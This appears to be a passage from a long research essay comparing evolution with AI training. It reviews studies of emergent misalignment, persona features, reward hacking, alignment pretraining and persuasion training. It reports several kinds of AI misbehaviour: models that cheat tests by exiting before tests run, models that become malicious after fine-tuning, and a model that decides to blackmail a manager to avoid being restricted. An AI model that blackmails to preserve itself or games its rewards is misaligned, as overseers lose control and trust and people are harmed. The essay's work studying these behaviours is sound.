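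Frank says that this law is a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. It applies equally to a statistician revising an estimate after seeing new data. The formula is too general for us to infer from it what an evolved or trained system will want. We might use Lande's equation to predict correctly that foxes will become tamer and still not know whether a tame fox enjoys human company or has merely stopped being afraid of it. Any lesson about motives has to come from the details of the two processes, which differ a good deal.

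### Evolving a learner and training one

Natural selection changes which genes are common. The genes guide the growth of a brain, which then learns from experience. Ben inherited a brain that could acquire the idea of a cupboard and the belief that Ana is looking in the wrong place, but he did not inherit the idea or the belief. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly sets the parameters that hold what a model has learned.

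For this reason, some researchers think training resembles learning within a lifetime more than it resembles evolution. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that evolution mostly designed the brain's learning algorithm, including its layout and what it treats as rewarding. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to people choosing a network's structure and training method, and a child's learning corresponds to gradient descent.

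A simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991 shows how evolution and learning can combine. Their simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators, and each had two neural networks. One chose the creature's actions. The other rated the creature's situation as good or bad, and the first learned from these ratings throughout the creature's life. The rating network never changed during a creature's life, so only evolution could improve it. A creature that inherited a poor rating network could get better at approaching predators until one ate it. Populations that could both evolve and learn did better than those that could do only one.

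The version of the origin-bias claim about motives largely concerns inherited ratings of this kind. If babies find an adult's attention rewarding, as Hrdy's account suggests, they will practise whatever attracts it and may become good at reading adults in the process. Parents can praise and scold a baby but cannot choose what it enjoys, whereas developers can choose what they reward a model for and change it from one day to the next.

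Learning within a lifetime is not a perfect comparison for gradient descent either. Cosmides and Tooby, who argued that mindreading and cooperation evolved together, think that people inherit many specialised abilities and motives and rely less on general learning. If they are right, a child starts with far more than a network with random parameters does. Even on Byrnes's view, a newborn has hunger and other drives before it has learned anything, and an untrained network has nothing similar.

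When chimpanzees respond more readily to a competitor than to a helper, they may have inherited the tendency or learned it from years of losing food. This ambiguity does not arise for a model that starts from random parameters, because it has inherited no social tendencies. Its tendencies must come from its design, its training and the instructions people give it. If the origin of a model's mindreading biases how the model uses it, that origin is an earlier stage of training, which developers can vary in an experiment.

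### Amount and speed of feedback

Selection provides very little information about any one animal. If a predator kills a monkey, the death does not show which of the monkey's genes, if any, contributed to it. The selection gradient exists only as a statistical pattern across many animals, which biologists estimate by regression (Watanabe, 2023, *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*). Gradient descent, by contrast, computes a separate slope for every parameter on each batch of text.

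In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that selection on our ancestors could convey only a handful of bits per generation. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose each couple has eight children and two survive to have their own. Selecting one child in four conveys at most two bits. At 25 years per generation, there have been 200,000 generations in the five million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The total is then at most 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes, about as much as a long chapter of plain text.

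The true limit could be much higher. In a simple model by the physicist David MacKay, a species that reproduces sexually gains far more information per generation than one that relies on mutation alone, because mixing the parents' genes lets selection act on many of them at once. Gradient descent still has much more information to use. The difference is smaller in some kinds of post-training, where the model writes a whole answer and receives a single score for it. That score contains almost as little information as a count of offspring, although the computer still uses it to adjust every parameter.

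Natural selection works slowly, which is one reason human motives, such as the craving for fatty food, outlast the conditions that favoured them. Training could reverse a tendency in a model within days, but it can correct only what affects the model's score. If a model would behave badly only in a situation that never comes up in training, even an exact gradient would not reflect that behaviour.

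Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that selection also has an advantage. It can change how an organism grows, so it sometimes finds deeper solutions, whereas gradient descent adjusts parameters within a layout that people have fixed.

### Whether a small genome made people honest

Yudkowsky and Soares think the amount of information each process can store helps explain why evolution produced real friendship and why training may not. They compare natural selection with the training of large models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. DNA has four kinds of base, so each base holds two bits. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits.

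| | Human genome | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 billion bases | 405 billion parameters |
| Storage per unit | 2 bits | 16 bits |
| Total | 750 megabytes | 810 gigabytes |

The model is therefore about a thousand times larger. Much of the genome is also repetitive, and only part of it affects the brain.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that among our ancestors, people whom others trusted did better. A person could earn trust by faking friendship and betraying others whenever it was safe and profitable, but this would require detailed knowledge of when betrayal is safe, and a small genome can't hold all of it. Genes that make someone actually care about friends are a simpler way to get much the same behaviour, so selection sometimes favoured them. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns in a model, so it could produce one that is honest only in situations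 where honesty improved its score. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, but they think it is much weaker than natural selection's.

They also offer what they call a wild guess that the models of 2024 were enormous collections of fairly shallow patterns. Llama 3.1 405B performs at most about 500 operations in sequence for each word or word fragment. But in 2025 they noted that newer models seemed less shallow, and that models which write out their reasoning can build on earlier steps.

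The size comparison is correct, but it does not show which solution training will find. A large network has room for thousands of separate rules and may still learn a general one. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random labels, which followed no rule, and the networks memorised the labels. When trained on the correct labels, the same kinds of network classified most new pictures correctly, which they could not have done by memorising alone.

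Llama is also small compared with the text it learned from. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion words and word fragments. At roughly four bytes each, these take up 60 terabytes, about 74 times as much as the model. Even with compression, the model could not have stored all of this text, so it had to rely heavily on general patterns.

A small genome doesn't reliably produce kindness either. Lions have a genome about the same size as ours, and males often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite lions as evidence that most evolved animals differ from humans in this respect. People with strong psychopathic traits also have genomes as small as everyone else's.

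McNally and colleagues' simulated networks are a better guide to the effects of pressure for simplicity. The penalty for extra nodes favoured networks that always cooperated or networks that always defected, depending on their opponents. Pressure for simplicity may therefore favour unconditional behaviour, but not kindness in particular.

People store most of what they know in their brains, not their genomes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons with perhaps a thousand connections each, or 86 trillion connections, over 200 times the number of parameters in Llama. The genome has only one bit for every 14,000 of these connections, so it cannot specify them individually, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that inborn motives have to be fairly simple to encode. But an adult brain has plenty of capacity to learn when lying is safe, and many adults do learn this. If they still care about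 their friends afterward, it is probably because they inherited the feeling and continue to find friendship rewarding, not because they lack the capacity for anything more calculating.

Yudkowsky and Soares make another argument that does not depend on storage. Our ancestors needed to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out when they could safely lie, so caring about honesty may have evolved before that ability. Language models usually acquire the two in the opposite order, because they learn to predict many kinds of liars before developers train them to be honest. This difference is a better reason than size to doubt that training will repeat what evolution did, but we cannot predict from it what training will produce instead.

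### Intelligence without a struggle for survival

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reassuring argument that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct, and that their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". A network does not have to find food, escape predators or leave offspring for training to continue. Developers can delete a model they trained to help people without making the next model any less helpful.

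LeCun is right that this removes one source of selfish motives. But intelligence that can serve any goal people set will not necessarily serve only those goals, just as the exaptation argument does not show that mindreading is equally likely to serve every goal. A system can also acquire a motive for survival without having evolved one. Almost any long-term aim gives it a reason to avoid being switched off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Models may also pick up survival motives from their training text, which was written by people, who did evolve.

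Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems are subject to natural selection. Natural selection does not need DNA. According to Richard Lewontin, it occurs wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems differ from one another, and developers base new ones on old ones or at least reuse designs and data that worked. Successful systems spread as customers adopt them and rival companies imitate them. Hendrycks points out that web browsers, which do not have offspring, changed in a similar way.

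Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems with undesirable traits. For example, two companies might have equally skilled AI agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more. If its profits lead other companies to copy it, agents like it will become more common, even though no one intended to build agents that break the law. Hendrycks also notes that a product can spread because it is useful or because it only appears to be.

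Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it spreads its own information at others' expense, whatever it intends. An AI system that takes over somebody's job is often selfish in this sense, even if it does the work faithfully and has no wish to displace anyone. De Waal's distinction between motives and evolutionary benefits applies here too. Systems may spread because they bring profit, but it does not follow that they want profit or want to spread.

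### Wild animals and domesticated ones

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that these are only a minimum. Selection in the wild works on many small, random variations, which pass from parent to offspring. AI developers often make large, deliberate changes with some idea of their effects, and they borrow ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier models. Boudry and Friederich think that the more a process is guided by intelligent planning, the less it resembles natural selection in the wild.

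They think domestication is a better comparison. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have. But breeders decide which dogs mate, and for thousands of years they have mostly rejected those that attack people. Fierce competition for survival among dogs has therefore produced mostly friendly animals. Boudry judges domestication by whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because many choose their own mates. AI systems were still domesticated when he wrote in 2025, because people decided which ones to develop and release.

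Selective breeding matches AI training better than natural selection does in one important respect, because somebody chooses the goal. Developers also choose the data and tasks, as a breeder controls the surroundings in which a dog has to behave well. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, since a breeder has to wait for a suitable puppy, while a developer can adjust every parameter after each batch of examples. Breeders also started with wolves, which had a strong instinct for self-preservation. Breeding has never fully removed that instinct, and Boudry notes that dogs still bite and resist going to the vet.

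But breeders select for behaviour, and a dog may refrain from biting because it likes people or because it fears them. The Siberian breeders tried to select against fear itself, but they too could judge a fox only by how it acted. Developers who reward good answers face the same difficulty, because selecting systems by their behaviour does not amount to controlling their motives.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that commercial competition makes products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison works best for faults that customers can see, and a customer may never find out that an AI system gave a false account of its work. Competition will not favor honest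 systems if systems that only appear honest sell just as well.

Selection among whole systems is also limited in what it can achieve. If companies compared 32 models and all copied the best, their choice would provide at most five bits of information. That could favour a broad tendency that some of the models already have, such as a readiness to cut corners, but it could not build an elaborate new one. Gradient descent does far more to shape each model. Hendrycks expects this to change if AI systems begin to design their successors, because thousands of generations could then pass in the time that one takes now.

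The two sides agree about that possibility. Boudry and Friederich accept that highly intelligent AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing without supervision and competing to survive. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. In a notice about their paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that such systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Müller and his co-authors want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), welcomes their use of evolutionary theory but thinks we are further from the dangerous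 scenario than they suggest.

### Whether the analogy is still useful

Yudkowsky and Soares also use human evolution as a warning about AI training. Selection favoured genes that led to more offspring, yet people use contraception. Developers who train an AI system to pursue one goal could likewise end up with a system that pursues a different one.

By 2026, critics of this argument had objected that evolution has no goals, so people who use contraception are not departing from anyone's plan. They also say the failure is unsurprising because selection acts on genomes, and there may be no way for a genome to build a brain that reliably cares about something as abstract as spreading its genes. For most of human history, nobody had the concept of a gene. A language model can represent abstract ideas, including what its developers intend, so training could in principle connect its motives to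 those ideas. Some critics also doubt that humans are a clear case of failure, since most people want humanity to continue and there are now more than eight billion of us.

Their most far-reaching objection is that researchers no longer need the analogy. In 2005, a loose comparison with evolution may have been some of the best evidence about how advanced AI would behave. Researchers can now train a model in a particular way and observe what it does in situations its training did not cover. Similarly, someone predicting the casualties in a particular war would study the armies involved and pay little attention to the average for all past wars.

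Defenders have replied that gradient descent has no goals either. The relevant goals belong to the people who set up the training, and their system can still end up with different ones. Others would give up the analogy but keep its conclusion. They argue that a network with billions of parameters can achieve a low error in many ways, so the error alone does not show how the network will behave outside training, and that human evolution is only one illustration of this. Some have also suggested that the comparison will become more apt if future systems learn how to learn, as brains evolved to do.

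The critics are right that experiments on a model are better evidence about that model than the history of apes is. The experiments cover only models that exist and situations that somebody thought to test, but we cannot use evolution to predict the rest. Evolution produced both humans who comfort strangers and lions that kill cubs, so we cannot derive from it a general rule about which motives training will produce.

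The comparison does support the weaker claim that a training criterion does not by itself determine the motives it produces. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 questions and uses a program to check every answer. One possible model tells the truth whenever it can, and another does so only when somebody can check. Both give the same 10,000 answers, so the criterion does not favour either. Which one the developer gets depends on other things, such as the network's design and what it learned beforehand. To tell them apart, the developer has to find a question whose answer the model believes nobody can check.

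## What language models take from human text

A language model has already learned a great deal from text, nearly all of it written by people, by the time developers start rewarding it for good answers. Predicting what people write often depends on working out what they are thinking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story that a pretrained model completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he has been trying to get the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write such a story, a model has to keep track of what Linda does not know and what David wants.

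Training rewards a network for tracking characters' motives as well as their beliefs. The network should predict that Ben will lie to Ana about the cake if earlier pages show he is greedy, and that he will give her a hint if they show he is kind. It also has to model the writer, who may be joking or trying to sell something.

Mindreading learned by predicting text has an origin with no counterpart in evolution. In every hypothesis about our ancestors, the skill spread because it helped the mindreader, for example to win food from a rival or care from an adult. A network gains nothing when a swindler in a novel gets away with the money. Gradient descent corrects it in the same way whether it mispredicts a swindler or a nurse, so the network learns from text shaped by human motives without facing the pressures that formed those motives. The text also represents these motives in different proportions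 from daily life, because murder is far more common in novels and people rarely write down the small favours they do for each other.

Therefore, neither the competitive nor the cooperative account applies to a pretrained model. If the model's mindreading has a motivational bias, the bias must come from the characters in the text and from how later training uses them.

### The persona selection model

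Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their persona selection model sets out an idea that several other people had proposed before them:

1. During pretraining, a network learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
2. Developers turn it into an assistant by giving it a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and having it predict the Assistant's next words.
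3. Post-training refines the network's picture of this character, including its personality, beliefs and goals.
4. The traits of this character then largely determine how the system behaves, even in situations that post-training did not cover.

Marks and colleagues suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer in that situation. In an idealised version, training works like updating the odds on a hypothesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious. An honest programmer leaves a security hole in 5 per cent of answers, and a malicious one in 50 per cent. Each insecure answer in the training data then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After two such answers, honesty and malice are about equally likely, and after three, malice is about ten times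 as likely. But if the user has asked for insecure code to show to a class, both programmers would supply it, and the odds stay the same. Marks and colleagues think this idealised version is somewhat too strong, because post-training also adds things the pretrained network lacked.

Some evidence that language models draw on characters they have read about comes from odd behaviour that developers would have had no reason to reward. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover.

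Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers can often find features, patterns of internal activity that stand for concepts, and most features seem to survive post-training. In 2025 Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in this activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to how evolution adapted early vertebrates' forelimb bones for several purposes instead of growing new limbs from scratch. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the ability to simulate characters would be an exaptation. It developed because it improved predictions, and post-training co-opted it to run an assistant.

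Marks and colleagues do not know how complete this account is. At one extreme, the network might have aims of its own and use the Assistant only as a mask. At the other, it might be like an operating system, with no aims except those of the characters it runs. In between, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters wants that. They expect that much heavier post-training could create aims that belong to no character, although post-training grew substantially during 2025 and they had not noticed the account becoming less useful. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence for the account look stronger than it is.

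One of their own experiments is some evidence against the view that the network merely predicts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained network usually gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected the prediction of what the user would report. The Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or the network itself may have acquired the preferences.

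### Predicting drunk people

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that predicting people does not make a system similar to them. A system can predict friendly people without becoming friendly, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They compare a language model to someone shut in a box who has to predict a conversation between two utterly alien creatures, with trillions of examples to study. The person could become very good at this without wanting anything the aliens want.

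The persona selection model separates the network from the character it writes, so the character can be friendly even if the network is not. The system's behavior depends on which character post-training draws out. If a program predicts what a drunk driver would do next, and its predictions steer a real car, the car will swerve even though the program is not drunk. By the same reasoning, a system that always writes what an honest assistant would write gives honest answers, whatever the network is like.

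The weak point in this answer is the word "always". Someone who cares about honesty has a reason to stay honest in an unfamiliar situation. A network that only predicts an honest character will keep doing so unless another character, or some aim of its own, becomes a better fit. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that skill at predicting kindness is no evidence of kindness, but their argument does not establish how stable a character will be once training has selected it, which researchers can test by experiment.

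### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, further training on a narrow task, which researchers call fine-tuning. The data consisted of 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. Besides writing insecure code, the fine-tuned models praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a wish to control humans in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented insecure code as educational.

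Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on bad advice in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model with 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on wrong advice about cars, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect. Some models trained this way wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" persona.

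Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. In ordinary text, the strongest of these had been most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activity made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens a nasty character learned in pretraining because that character makes the bad answers more likely, and that the model takes on the character's other traits as well. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment to almost nothing, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

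In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of persona features in four models whose parameters are public. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

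These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning on bad code amplifies something the network had already learned from text. It is less certain that this is a character, because several of the ten features in GPT-4o concerned sarcasm, understatement or fiction in general, and a network might store many kinds of bad behaviour close together. Either way, the security holes contained no plan to control humans, so the models must have learned to associate the two in earlier training. The origin of these models' social skill therefore affected what they later used it for.

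### The same behaviour on request

The result with educational code suggests that models learn from both the answer and the apparent reason for it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with a harmless example by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both everywhere. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

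They then did the same with insecure code, placing the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example. When tested without that sentence, the model still wrote insecure code, but its broader misalignment had almost disappeared. A more specific sentence, saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors, also worked. A similar sentence that did not mention errors had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

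Tan and colleagues explain this in terms of gradient descent. If the instruction has already made a bad answer likely, the error is small, so training does little to change the network's general behaviour. On the persona account, the instruction explains the bad answer, so the answer is no longer evidence about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. The two explanations are compatible because the first describes how training adjusts the parameters and the second describes what the parameters represent.

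Another of Tan and colleagues' results is harder to explain by character. Models became misaligned after training on answers that expressed only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A person with such tastes is not obviously more likely to want to harm people. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network still associates these answers with malice, and the "evil assistant" instruction did reduce the effect. But their suggestion comes close to assuming what the persona account is supposed to explain.

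The protection is also incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after training on the educational code, but only when a question contained cues from the training data, such as a statement that the task was educational. Mixing bad examples with good ones produced the same pattern. In one dataset, a fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were safe. GPT-4o trained on it gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In another experiment, models trained partly on insecure code behaved well in ordinary conversation but badly when asked to answer in a format used for code. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training mixture, 22 per cent of GPT-4o's answers in that format were misaligned.

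In these models, features of the context in which a behaviour was learned now trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn different personas for different contexts, which fits the persona account loosely. But one of that account's main attractions was that knowing the Assistant's character should let us predict what it will do in new situations, and this is lost if the persona changes with context. Someone who tested the fish model only with ordinary questions would have concluded that its character was fine.

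Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether documents could provide the same protection as an instruction. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any test can run. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose faults. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even in debates and under hostile instructions. They then trained it on programming problems it could pass only by cheating.

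In ordinary human text, people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways too. A model trained on some 200 million words and word fragments of documents arguing against this link still became broadly misaligned when it learned to cheat. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents. By contrast, a sentence in the instructions calling the cheating acceptable kept misalignment about as low as in models that never cheated. When Jose and Stastny used other documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. The researchers conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

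### Changing how the text portrays AI

Since the Assistant is an AI, it may resemble the AI systems in its training text, many of which are villains. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining four networks that differed mainly in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion words and word fragments. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the main collection. For the other two, they added invented documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one network's documents and well in the other's.

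The researchers then told each network that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the network was designing its successor and could make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the network's own. Some of the situations came from articles and had matching invented documents, while others came from a textbook and had none.

| What the network read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
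|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones and also helped with questions that had no matching documents. Some of the difference remained after all four networks went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the network that had read good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one that had read ordinary text. Oddly, the network that had read extra bad examples did better after post-training than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour is easier to train away once a network represents it clearly.

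A choice between two written options is a limited test. It measures what a network predicts an AI assistant will do, which is close to testing recall of the stories. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test with a larger model and some of the same documents. The researchers added the documents near the end of pretraining, a stage called midtraining, and then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. The expected differences appeared in the multiple-choice questions, though they were smaller. In conversations, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did not consistently do better than the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, with chances to cheat or break rules in secret, the three did not differ significantly on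 average.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training overrides a motive a model has acquired from documents. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers choose a crew for a trading voyage. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers trained each model on 190 million words and word fragments from one of the sets, then on 8,192 examples that fitted either motive because the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

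When the two motives later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The examples were consistent with either motive, and the documents determined which one each model usually followed. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell to 13 per cent in the first model and profit-seeking fell to 46 per cent in the second. In conversation, the first model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making money.

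Anthropic combined documents explaining how a model should behave with examples of good behaviour, then tested how often models misbehaved when acting as agents. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one open model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced it nearly as much.

The experiments suggest that what a model reads affects its motives most where later training leaves them open. This resembles the effect that the origin-bias claim describes in people, except that 164 examples can undo it in a model. But a motive that researchers install with a few hundred million words of invented documents may be unusually easy to remove. The link between cheating and other kinds of bad behaviour comes from the whole of human writing, and in Jose and Stastny's experiment it was much harder to remove. The two experiments used different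 models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Empathy without a human brain

A model might also take empathy from human text. In another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model cannot acquire empathy the way humans did. In their account, our ancestors understood others by using their own brains as a template, and shared pain was a by-product. An untrained network, they argue, has to learn about people from scratch, as something unlike itself. It has no toes or pain signals, so it cannot work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining its own, and it cannot predict what people will find funny by considering what amuses it.

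This is true of a network at the start of training, but by the end of pretraining it has built detailed machinery for representing people's feelings. If the persona selection model is roughly right, post-training reuses that machinery for the Assistant. While people may use themselves to model others, a language model would then be using others to model itself. This resembles Carruthers's view that people's self-knowledge came from turning mindreading inward. A model could therefore represent itself and others in the same way without having started from itself.

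Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such shared representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. They then subtracted the average over all emotions to get a characteristic pattern for each one. The patterns responded to meaning and not only to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller and claimed to feel great, the pattern for "terrified" was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000.

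The researchers then used dialogues in which the two speakers felt different emotions. The model represented a speaker's emotion in much the same way whether the speaker was the user, the Assistant or an invented character with an ordinary name, so it has no special way of representing the Assistant's emotions. But it represented the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's along nearly perpendicular directions, which means that either can change with little effect on the other. The model therefore keeps the Assistant's emotions separate from those of the person it is talking to.

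That is a poor basis for emotional contagion but may be a better one for sympathy. When the user's feelings should have differed from the Assistant's, as in a message from someone nervous about AI, the pattern for "loving" rose as the Assistant's reply began. The model seemed to prepare a warm answer without first copying the user's state. It did not fully separate the two speakers' emotions, because its representation of the other person's emotion also seemed to include how the current speaker might react. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

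Another of their experiments illustrates that a shared representation does not amount to concern either. An early version of the model played an AI assistant at a company and learned from emails that a manager, Kyle, was about to restrict it and that he was having an affair. The pattern for "desperate" rose sharply when the model read Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. The same pattern was active again when the model noted that it had seven minutes left and decided to exploit his desperation by blackmailing him. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, blackmail became more common, and when they strengthened the pattern for "calm", it became much rarer.

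Concern also requires a motive, such as wanting Kyle to be all right even when his interests conflict with one's own task. In this scenario, a representation of desperation that applies to any character did not supply that motive, and it made matters worse when it was active for the Assistant.

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes a way to train a network to represent itself and others more similarly. The method runs the network on a sentence about itself and on a matching sentence about someone else, measures the difference between the two patterns of internal activity, and uses gradient descent to reduce it. The researchers reasoned that a liar has to keep what he knows separate from what his victim believes, so a network that blurs the two should be less able to lie. They applied the method to three language models and tested them on a scenario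 designed to reveal deception.

But helping often depends on the same distinction. Ben can tell Ana where the cake is only because he notices that she does not know. If training blurred that distinction, a model might lie less because it had become worse at judging what others believe, even though its goals had not changed. One test would be whether the trained model can still recognise when someone's false belief works to its advantage, and whether it then corrects that belief.

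## How later training directs social skill

A pretrained model can predict what a swindler or a nurse would say, partly by working out what each knows. If developers then reward the model for getting a particular result from people, the exaptation argument leads us to expect that it will use this skill to get that result. The origin-bias claim, applied to models, is that pretraining will continue to bias how the model uses the skill. Researchers can test this by comparing the trained model with a copy saved before the later training.

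### Winning over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

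For each item, a model wrote two messages, reasoning in writing before each. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, who commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing message and trained the model to reproduce the winner and the reasoning that led to it. In the second method, which they call text feedback, the model also had to predict what each audience member had thought, which is close to direct practice at mindreading.

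They tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task. After text feedback, Qwen beat its untrained self in 50.5 per cent of sales contests, 53.0 per cent of election contests and 57.5 per cent of social media contests. Llama's figures were 55.9, 54.9 and 52.4 per cent. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content and flagged these proportions:

| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after text feedback | Llama before | Llama after text feedback |
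|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misleading claims | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
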